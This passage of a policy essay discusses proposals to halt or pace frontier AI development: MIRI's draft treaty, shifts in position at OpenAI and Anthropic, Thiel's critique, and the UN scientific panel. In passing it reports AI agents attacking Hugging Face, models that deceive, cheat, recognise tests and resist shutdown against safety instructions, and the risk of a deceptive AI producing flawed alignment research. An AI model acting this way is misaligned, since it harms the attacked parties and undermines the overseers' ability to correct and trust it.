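Some people, including Großmann, think alignment is unsolvable. If they are right, a halt that lasts until alignment is solved would be permanent. Some supporters would accept this, and Finke notes that a few authors want certain levels of AI capability never to exist. But governments that signed because they expected a safe superintelligence in twenty years might not accept a permanent ban.

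A halt would also be more likely to fail the longer it had to last. If it had a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 40 per cent chance of lasting thirty. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to choose between the danger of a secret project and the danger of abandoning the treaty to build a superintelligence themselves.

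A treaty alone would therefore be enough to prevent a disaster from superintelligence only if it never failed. People would still miss any benefits of a safe superintelligence and have to live with the faults of existing AI. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that the draft treaty would not require anyone to delete. A temporary halt could still be worthwhile if it let researchers continue their work and gave them time to solve alignment.

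### What alignment researchers could still do

Much alignment research would remain legal. Researchers could study the internal workings of existing models and look for hidden aims. They could train models with up to 10^22 FLOP without permission, and retrain existing models on a larger scale under supervision. Reaching 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100s about two weeks. The technical body could approve safety evaluations above the main limit, although the United States or China could veto them.

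Many alignment methods also make AI more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, helps a chatbot do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into popular products. If someone invented a comparable method during the halt, the technical body would have to decide whether it was alignment or a forbidden advance in capability. Alignment researchers could avoid this problem by concentrating on methods for inspecting models, but they would be making that choice because of the treaty rather than for scientific reasons.

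In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose objected to a pause, arguing that alignment, like other engineering, improves through feedback from real systems. On this view, researchers who cannot build new models will have to guess about them. Later evidence gives her some support. Shen and colleagues found an ethical gap between AI teams and single agents on business proposals, but it almost disappeared from one Claude model to the next, so someone who could study only the older model would have misjudged the newer one. Scher also notes that models have become better at recognising tests, a problem that earlier models would not have shown so clearly.

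A supporter of the halt can reply that researchers are far from understanding the models they already have. It took outside investigators to establish how OpenAI's agents had organised the attack on Hugging Face, and much about it remains uncertain. Belrose's argument also has a limit, because if the only way to discover a dangerous failure is to build a system that has it, at some level of capability the discovery itself could be catastrophic. A halt of a few years would probably do little harm to alignment research, because so much about existing models is left to study, but after twenty years the lack of new models might be a serious handicap.

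### Leaving the research to AI

Another proposal is to pause only briefly and have AI systems do the alignment research. Thousands of copies working day and night might make decades of progress in a year. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to help might be unable to solve the hardest problems quickly, more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and either might not be trying to help.

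Whether unreliable AI researchers could help solve alignment depends largely on how easy their answers are to check. People can confirm a mathematical proof that they could not have found, so they can safely accept one from a machine they distrust. Nobody yet knows whether a solution to alignment would be like that. If it were, unreliable AI researchers could still be very useful, but if it were more like a long argument with many questionable steps, a deceptive system could produce one that was convincing but wrong.

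The proposal is partly compatible with the treaty, since existing models could keep running and some could work on alignment. But an AI that is good at alignment research is probably also good at making AI more capable. One of Scher's suggestions is to stop chips from running any model that can do forbidden research, which could block the best assistants for alignment researchers. If the halt began after such models existed, it would face this conflict from the start.

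### How much control a long halt would need

Also in 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett who co-wrote the MIRI draft) argued that an indefinite halt would require something close to a world state, because cheaper computing would enable more and more people to break the rules and only a very powerful body could watch them all.

The table above supports this argument if research continues. The draft would closely monitor a few thousand researchers to avoid having to monitor billions of computer owners. It leaves taxation, war and most other matters to national governments, and relies on their police and intelligence services for much of the monitoring. If the research ban worked, this arrangement might fall well short of a world state. If some research continued despite the ban, governments would have to choose between lower chip limits with more surveillance and a treaty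 that no longer served its purpose.

Even the narrower kind of surveillance could do harm. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, workplaces without personal devices, lie detectors, and automatic screening of what people ask AI systems. An authoritarian government could use that screening to look for political dissent while claiming to look for illegal research. Scher acknowledges that governments could use the methods for repression, and that some would need extremely careful safeguards.

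Scher and colleagues answer that the present race is more likely to lead to tyranny. They expect that between one and ten people would control an aligned superintelligence, which could give its builder unmatched economic and military power. A halt would give societies time to prepare for this. Scher and colleagues also propose limiting each agency's powers, requiring several governments to approve some actions, and making more of the process public.

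This is a good answer to someone who expects alignment to succeed soon. It is weaker coming from people who think it probably will not, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would not make anyone a dictator. They have to justify the halt mainly as a way to avoid extinction, and count the added risk of tyranny as a drawback. The comparison also leaves out intermediate options, such as strict licensing, which might reduce the danger from the race without restricting research.

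### Prohibition or a slower pace

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that an international prohibition on superintelligence is the only solution, because AI capabilities are growing much faster than people's ability to understand and control them. He added that even if a scientist solved alignment, nothing would stop another company or country from building superintelligence without the solution. Miotti therefore thinks governments would have to act whether or not the technical work succeeded.

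Miotti believes a ban is enforceable because a few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. Satellites can also detect large data centres. Countries in the agreement could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build a superintelligence. He warns that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and concludes that governments should act now.

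That warning also exposes a gap in his plan. If better algorithms are the problem, a ban that controlled only chips and data centres would delay the danger for a limited time, however early it began. The MIRI draft adds limits on research for this reason, but Miotti's essay does not propose them. His comparison with nuclear weapons is also less reassuring than he suggests, since nobody knows how much the world relied on luck to avoid nuclear war.

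Amodei shares much of the alarm, but in September 2026 he called for a slower pace and independent evaluators. The best argument for this approach is that researchers would keep getting evidence from each new generation of models. Developers could stop if the evaluators found something dangerous, and nobody would have to outlaw research or threaten countries that had not signed a treaty. The approach resembles the outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model in which rival firms let their technology advance only as fast as safety research. It also requires less political agreement than any ban. MIRI expects governments to begin with modest steps such as secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and the channel for incident warnings that Washington and Beijing were planning in November 2026 would be one such step.

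Miotti thinks testing before release falls far short of what the danger requires. Evaluators can show that a system is able to do something dangerous, but they cannot yet show that it is unable to. Scher says nobody can currently set a reliable upper limit on what an AI can do. A slower pace is therefore safe only if each new model is a small enough step that a missed danger would not be fatal. The MIRI draft states a preference for limiting capability, but it limits computing instead because nobody can predict capability. A reliable way to measure the most that a system could do would make a slower pace safer and give governments better grounds for ending a halt.

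## Whether alignment organisations have drifted into governance projects

Several organisations that now call for AI development to stop or slow down began with technical research. Critics say they failed at that research and turned to politics instead. The critics call this drift, meaning a change of aim from technical alignment to governance that new evidence or argument does not justify. Defenders say the organisations changed their plan because it had stopped working.

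Suppose a laboratory is working on a vaccine during an epidemic. If its trials fail and it starts campaigning for a quarantine, its work changes completely, but its aim is still to prevent deaths. If it campaigned while the trials were going well, or continued after the epidemic ended, people would reasonably wonder what it was trying to achieve. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish drift from a justified change of plan.

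| Evidence | Suggests a justified change | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | a particular result or argument made the old plan look worse or the new one better | the reasons are vague, or applied just as well before the change |
| Timing | the change followed that result | the change came first, or followed money or attention |
| Goal | the organisation still wants to prevent the same harm, and would stop if someone else prevented it | the rules have become the goal |
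| Who gains | the organisation bears much of the cost | the organisation gains power, money or protection from rivals |

None of this evidence is decisive, since an organisation can profit from a change that is also right. The same evidence can be used to judge organisations that move away from governance, though critics of drift mention such moves less often.

### MIRI gives up on solving alignment in time

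MIRI has changed the most. It spent most of its first two decades on theory, and in December 2020 it told supporters that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed. ChatGPT came out two years later and brought AI into ordinary political conversation. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (January 2024) said that policymakers had begun to discuss the risk of extinction, and that this gave "a glimmer of hope".

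According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI made communication and policy its top priority because its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the new objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the research together. The draft treaty followed in 2025. MIRI still did some technical work, but a member of its communications team, replying to a forum post by Roko, said it did much less alignment research than before.

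MIRI's reasons for turning to governance are specific, and the timing fits them. Its research had failed three years earlier, and governments had started to listen about a year earlier. Its goal also seems unchanged, because the treaty it proposes is meant to last only until people know how to build a superintelligence safely. MIRI would gain attention and perhaps donations from a successful campaign, but the treaty would give power to the United States and China.

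MIRI is hard to describe as a technical body that acquired political ambitions. Its earlier work was never purely technical, because its plan included a pivotal act, which meant acting without other people's consent. It has since moved to asking governments for their consent.

The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* draws a stronger conclusion than its reasons support. The failure of one small institute's research programme is good evidence that the institute should try something else, but much weaker evidence that nobody will solve alignment in time. By then, far larger teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were working on the problem with different methods. A person could therefore approve of MIRI's change of plan without accepting its forecast. One reader who welcomed the update wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do work that needed different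 skills.

### OpenAI moves away from regulation and partly back

In May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. For projects above a certain capability level, this body would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies could use them. Two months later, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team that would try to align superintelligence within four years. The company's call for an international authority therefore did not replace its alignment research, which it was expanding at the same time.

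OpenAI's commitments to alignment research and government regulation both weakened. The company disbanded its alignment team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned. That August it opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and in May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

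If drift includes unjustified moves in either direction, OpenAI's retreat from the idea of an international authority looks more like drift than MIRI's move does. No published result had made superintelligence look easier to align. OpenAI had some new evidence about competition, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a surprisingly good model in January 2025, but rivalry with China was already one of the problems that an international authority was supposed to solve. The retreat also suited OpenAI because it was raising a lot of money and the new administration was hostile to regulation.

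In 2026 OpenAI moved partway back towards its earlier position. In July it endorsed an employees' letter, saying that the world might at some point need to slow the development of frontier models. It offered to help the US government and other laboratories develop ways to do so. In September, Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

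By then OpenAI had a strong reason to reconsider, because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It also had a commercial reason. Fortune (2026) reports that US officials had forced the company to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. A company that already faces improvised national controls may prefer agreed rules that also bind its competitors. Even so, OpenAI's position in July was milder than its founders' position three years earlier, when they described an authority with the power to carry out inspections.

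### What the employees asked for

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out in late July 2026, signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They warned that AI able to do AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

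The 2026 letter goes further than the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which many of the same people signed in 2023. That statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, but did not request any particular institution or power. The 2026 letter concerns the means to act, but only preparing them. Its signers did not call for a stop or a pause, and they disagree among themselves, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

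*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects some of the employees' reasons. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. A colleague at OpenAI opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. None of them asked for anything that requires a world authority, and some would clearly oppose one.

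A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the letter as Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether a system behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Until they can, Xerxes argued, the world needs the option of a coordinated slowdown. A move into governance on these grounds would be justified, because the request is based on a specific technical gap and closing the gap would remove the reason for it. But signing a letter is barely a move, since it takes a minute and most of the alignment researchers who signed presumably went back to alignment research.

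The letter is weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count from the first evening, when 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of the staff listed for Google and DeepMind. Those figures include every kind of employee, and many people may have missed the letter or feared annoying their managers. But a little under half of the signatures came from Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed.

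Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought the letter too soft. He wanted it to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research got out of control, and he objected to the word "pace" as evasive. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. Its vague wording helped it get support from people with incompatible plans, so a government that acted on it would still have to find out what the signatories had agreed to.

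### Anthropic drops a promise and then asks for rules

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to stop training more capable models if its safety measures failed to keep up. Around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic said that governments should enforce transparency about such policies and help measure the risks. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise, so that it would no longer hold back alone unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

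Four months later Anthropic asked for much stricter laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that transparency was the right demand while the risks were vague, but that they are now clear enough for binding rules. He cites the ability of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws. He bases the proposed rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Independent testers would examine large AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that might accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model's release.

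*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) goes beyond rules for individual models and proposes slowing the whole field in three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

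Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about a pause. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known how to use the time. He writes that studying the alignment of those early models would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

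These reasons explain only part of the change, though they are specific and the events came before the essay. Amodei also wants time for public debate, and he complains in June that Congress can take several years to act. Legislators could have used extra time in 2023 even if alignment researchers could not.

Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to stop when its safety measures are inadequate is harder to explain. In a note to the June essay, Amodei says that fixed lists of safety requirements work badly, because trivial items can take up 95 per cent of the effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks. That is a good reason to revise a list, but it does not explain dropping the promise. Competition explains it better, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a rule for everyone puts it at much less of a disadvantage. On this view, the February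 decision and the September proposal have the same logic. A critic can reply that Anthropic replaced a promise it could have kept by itself with one that depends on other people.

Amodei's aim seems to have stayed the same. In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he wants to use a slower pace for technical safety work. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is again a unilateral promise, but Anthropic would judge whether the condition was met.

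His international proposals fall well short of a world authority. Each member of the coalition of democracies he described in June would keep full authority over its own affairs. But he wants to deny outsiders advanced chips and make staying out less and less attractive.

### Rules that might protect the companies asking for them

A simpler explanation for all this is that AI companies want rules that protect their business. If a safety law cost every developer 20 million dollars a year, a company with annual revenue of 50 billion would hardly notice, but one with 40 million would have to spend half its revenue on compliance. An industry-wide slowdown can also protect the leader. If a follower is six months behind and both companies slow to half speed, the follower will need a year to reach the leader's current position.

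In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but observes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that he was not worried enough to delay the sale. The timing of Amodei's earlier proposals also raises a suspicion of self-interest. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic filed a draft for the share sale in early June and released a new model in the same week as his essay asking for binding rules.

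Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators who work inside Anthropic at its invitation. Bank supervisors also work inside banks, but the law puts them there and regulators can impose heavy fines. The evaluators have neither protection. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, somebody with a stake in the industry will probably be paying them. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed. By November there was some evidence for his doubts. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies had let evaluators in but had not given them all the access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

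Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit the self-interest explanation. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably also ask for a weak federal law that replaced stricter state laws, and for compliance with that law to shield it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei rejecting both. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have complied. His testing rules would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small companies, and they would let the government block Anthropic's own models.

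The charge that Anthropic's governance proposals serve its own interests is more plausible for chip export controls. Its Chinese competitors would lose most from tighter controls, which Amodei has consistently asked for. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to protect American dominance and exclude China from the governance of AI. Amodei openly says he does not want authoritarian states to get ahead, so the goal is hardly hidden, though other governments have good reason to dislike it.

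The self-interest explanation also becomes too flexible if people apply it to everyone. Romero reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support for the September essay. A leading company might support a slowdown to keep its lead, and a company that is behind might support one to catch up. If self-interest would explain support from either, their support is weak evidence that self-interest caused it. A company's behaviour under a rule that hurt it and helped a rival would be better evidence, for example if it delayed a finished model that an independent evaluator had objected to.

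The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* dates Anthropic's main report on self-improving AI to 4 June. A US order restricting foreigners' access to the company's newest models came later that month, which is some evidence that Anthropic's warnings were not a response to the order.

The charge of self-interest hardly applies to MIRI, which sells no AI and wants a halt that would destroy much of the value of AI companies. If AI firms had invented the danger to win favourable rules, it would be odd for the people who had warned of it longest to ask for rules that no AI firm wants.

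### Thiel's argument about fear

Peter Thiel accuses people who warn about AI of preparing the way for a world state. He made the argument in a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024 and developed it in four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. He uses the language of the Antichrist, a deceiver who in Christian prophecy rises to power before the end of the world. Thiel applies the name to either a person or a system that rules the whole world.

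His starting point is a gap in two old novels. Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, writing in the early 1900s, both imagined an Antichrist who takes over the world, but neither explained convincingly why people would submit. Thiel thinks that the atomic bomb supplied the reason. A 1946 film about it was called *One World or None*, and anyone who accepts that choice will take the one world. His argument can be put in six steps:

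1. Since 1945, people have had reason to fear that technology could destroy the world.
2. If they are frightened enough, they will accept a one-world state that promises peace and safety.
3. Prominent people who warn about such dangers are arguing for a state of this kind.
4. It would have no rivals and nobody could leave it, so it could be as bad as the catastrophe, and might fail to prevent the catastrophe anyway.
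5. Almost everyone worries about the catastrophe, but hardly anyone worries about the state.
6. Therefore people should worry more about the state.

The second step is about what fear causes, the third is about what certain people want, and the fourth and fifth compare two harms. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

### What fear has done so far

Fear does make people accept more government. Thiel's examples include the Patriot Act, which the United States passed after the September 2001 attacks and which he says has made it hard to hide money. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* compares his view to the historian Robert Higgs's argument that governments grow during crises. MIRI also fits part of the description, since it openly warns of extinction to win support for international control.

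But these governments were national ones, and frightened governments seem to want more power for themselves rather than for a body above them. Fear has seldom moved them towards a one-world state, even in the case that Thiel begins with. Fear of the bomb was intense in 1946, but the plan for an international authority still failed because neither superpower would trust it. After a pandemic that killed millions, members of the World Health Organization adopted a treaty in 2025 that explicitly denies the organisation any power to change national laws or order lockdowns. Trump and the Chinese state press both rejected Amodei's much milder proposal within days.

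This does not refute Thiel's thesis, which is about the future and which he calls speculative. Greater fear could have different results, as Bostrom also expects. A dominant state might use the fear to extend its own rule. Thiel considers this possibility when he calls the American empire a candidate both for the Antichrist and for the power that holds the Antichrist back.

### What the people he names want

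According to Reason, Thiel named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg in his lectures as people who "argue for world government to stop science". Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* reports that he also said this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

This claim is mostly wrong about Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yudkowsky spent years trying to work out how to build a superintelligence, and MIRI's draft treaty would not restrict research on uses such as medical diagnosis. Bostrom co-founded an association in 1998 to promote the use of technology to enhance human beings. In his paper on dangerous inventions, he gives no final verdict on stronger global governance, and he has warned of what a bad singleton could do, which is much the same thing Thiel fears.

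In an Atlantic article quoted by Gizmodo, Yudkowsky proposed ending the race to superintelligence "by international treaty, reining in all the companies simultaneously". A treaty between states covers one subject, and its members choose whether to sign and keep their own armies, courts and taxes, so it is not a world government. Thiel says that countries should perhaps negotiate trade treaties, so long as the negotiators do not believe in free trade and will fight over the details. By the same reasoning, he could accept an AI treaty negotiated by sceptics.

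Thiel counts tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system", so he could reply that enough treaties could together do what a world state would do, even if no single one did. Whether a country can refuse or leave an arrangement is therefore a better test than whether the arrangement is called a treaty. Thiel suggests this test himself when he compares a one-world state to an East Germany with no escape.

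The proposals differ a great deal in how easily a country could stay out. Countries could ignore the institution that Finland and Norway want to explore. They could stay out of Amodei's coalition but would find it hard to buy chips. Under MIRI's draft they could refuse to sign, but the members might still bomb their data centres if they tried to build a superintelligence. No country could opt out of that restriction, although people could still move between countries and governments could still disagree about everything else. So it is correct to reply that a treaty is not a world government, but this does not remove Thiel's worry about a world authority over AI.

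### Whether the state would be worse

Thiel puts the one-world state first on the grounds that nobody worries about it. Neglect can justify paying more attention to a danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is greater. A hospital that has spent years fighting infections may need to think more about falls, even if infections still kill more of its patients.

The danger of state tyranny is also less neglected than he suggests. Caplan and Bostrom wrote about permanent tyranny long before these lectures, Scher and colleagues discuss it as a drawback of their own treaty, and a whole section of Amodei's June essay is about preventing governments from using AI to seize power. World government is very unpopular with politicians, and an American president would get much more applause for opposing "globalist" regulation than for defending a world state.

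Thiel has two better arguments. The first is that a world state might not work, so people would live under it and still suffer the catastrophe when "somehow the AI still goes mad". An authority that could not recognise a dangerous system would have this problem. The second is that a society without growth would become nastier and more authoritarian, because people could gain only at each other's expense. He concludes that not developing risky technologies is even more dangerous than developing them.

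Thiel's argument is about politics and theology, but whether it is right for AI depends largely on a technical forecast of how powerful AI will become. In 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he expected AI to be about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. If so, a world authority would do far more harm than it prevented, and most alignment researchers would agree with him. They disagree mainly because they expect systems that could escape human control.

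### How much a motive can show

Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI, in 2005. Gizmodo points out that he also co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance software to governments, and that the Antichrist he warns of would threaten his business interests. If a suspicious motive could refute a proposal, it would refute Thiel's warning as well as Amodei's.

A suspect motive refutes neither argument, because a claim can be true whatever led someone to make it. A manufacturer of fire doors who lobbies for a law requiring them wants to sell doors, but testing the doors in fires would still show whether they save lives. Whether a slower pace would reduce the danger from AI depends on how fast AI is improving, what researchers could do with the extra time and whether competitors would comply. These facts would be the same even if Amodei were greedy or MIRI's staff had taken up politics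 because they were tired of mathematics.

Motives matter more when people have to take somebody's word for something. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is advancing too fast to control, and then a company that builds AI says that it is. If the company would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 10 per cent when it was false, she should raise her estimate to 69 per cent. If warnings attract investors, and the company would issue one 60 per cent of the time even when it was false, she should raise it only to 27 per cent. If the company would say the same thing regardless, her estimate should stay at 20 per cent. Discovering the company's motive can therefore remove the warning's value as evidence, but it is no reason to lower her estimate below the original 20 per cent.

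The two reasons in Amodei's September essay therefore deserve different degrees of trust. Outside investigators examined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's main rival, the company the attack embarrassed most, supplied the records and did not dispute that its agents were responsible. The claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development depends much more on figures that AI companies produce about themselves. Those figures should carry less weight until outsiders can check them, and the need for such checks is a reason to want evaluators inside the companies and to care who pays them.

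## Arguments for and against keeping the two kinds of work apart

If an institution studies AI systems and also campaigns for a treaty, people who have to take its word will reasonably wonder whether it would have reported the same findings whatever the evidence showed. One solution is to divide the work, so that some people establish how the systems behave and others decide what to do about it. The UN has been trying this since 2025, with a scientific panel and a separate forum for policy.

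### A panel that may not prescribe

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote in August, sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They have to disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, where the panel presents its report and governments and other groups discuss policy. Neither body can bind anyone or deal with military AI. The military exclusion is a large gap because military rivalry is one of the main reasons a state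 might refuse to slow down.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Dialogue. It concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that some AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory tests in order to avoid being shut down. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. The panel recommended neither a halt nor more research alone, so supporters of either could cite its findings.

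The panel did offer some mild advice, writing that closing the gaps it had found would take sustained investment in countries' capacity to evaluate and use AI. Its co-chairs have also gone further in public than the panel did in its report. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who leads the panel with Yoshua Bengio, told UN News (2026) that AI needed a multilateral solution and that the UN was the body that could provide it. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). He is free to urge action in that role. Ressa was presumably speaking for herself, but people who distrust the UN are unlikely to separate her opinion from the panel's findings.

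The panel's September brief on the attack on Hugging Face is mostly about alignment. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation of why misalignment differs from incompetence. As systems improve, one that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge will make fewer, but one with the wrong goal may do more harm because it gets better at pursuing that goal. A diplomat needs to understand this before negotiating about AI agents, and can understand it without accepting any plan for governing them.

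### What separation protects

The most ordinary reason for dividing the work is that few people are good at both technical alignment and governance. Someone who can find a hidden aim in a neural network may be a poor negotiator, and most negotiators lack that technical skill. But this is only a reason to give the two jobs to different people, who can still work in the same organization, as surgeons and accountants do in a hospital.

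A better argument for separate institutions is that political opponents can then cooperate on the science. The panel includes two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China, Russia and most of Europe on the same side (AP, 2026). In November, the Second Committee split much more evenly over the Russian draft about the panel and the Dialogue. Mexico voted for that draft but, according to EconoTimes, called for respect for the two bodies' existing mandates. These votes are consistent with the idea that rivals can share a scientific panel more easily than they can agree on how to discuss rules, but they are weak evidence for it because the texts were different and Russia's authorship probably reduced support for the second one.

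Despite the panel's modest mandate, the United States cast one of the two votes against the appointments. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". The US mission also said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies, although the panel has no such authority. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links with Russian state institutions. A promise not to make recommendations will not reassure a government that objects to who runs a body.

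Separation may do more to earn the trust of ordinary readers. People who share Thiel's suspicion that warnings about AI prepare the way for a world state have less reason to reject a finding that comes without a proposed treaty. Bengio made a related point in September, after several researchers had publicly predicted human extinction. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that he wanted to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. At the same event, panel member Joëlle Barral said that "investing in fear" was not very helpful. She is an executive at Google DeepMind, which has its own reasons to prefer a calm public, so scientists who stay out of policy may still have other interests.

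Separation could also protect safety research when governments change. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of safety tests, and his administration set up an AI Safety Institute. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived and went on testing models, although the new administration dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testing outlasted the rule, as defenders of separation would expect, but this is a single case, and the tests were also useful to an administration concerned about Chinese AI. Members of the UN panel serve three-year terms, until February 2029, but this gives the panel limited protection because the General Assembly can reconsider its terms of reference during a review in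 the session that begins in September 2027.

### What independence costs

Tony Oweke, who negotiated about AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments may ignore scientists who are completely isolated from them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deals with this by having governments help to choose its questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while the scientists remain responsible for the evidence.

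Governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved. But approval has become harder as climate policy has become more divisive, and each round of IPCC reports takes six or seven years. On that schedule, a round that began when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would finish in 2028 or 2029. The AI panel reports every year and can publish briefs in between, though the briefs get less scientific scrutiny. This makes it faster than the IPCC, but with somewhat less checking and much less commitment from governments. That is probably the right choice for a field that changes so quickly, but it leaves governments free to praise the panel's report without acting on it.

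Negotiators also bargained over how independent the panel should be. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, perhaps because it is hard to fill a panel on frontier AI without people who have worked on it.

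### Political choices that look technical

Critics of separation argue that a decision can look technical only because nobody has noticed who made it. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made an early version of this argument in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They noted that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, could limit the dangers.

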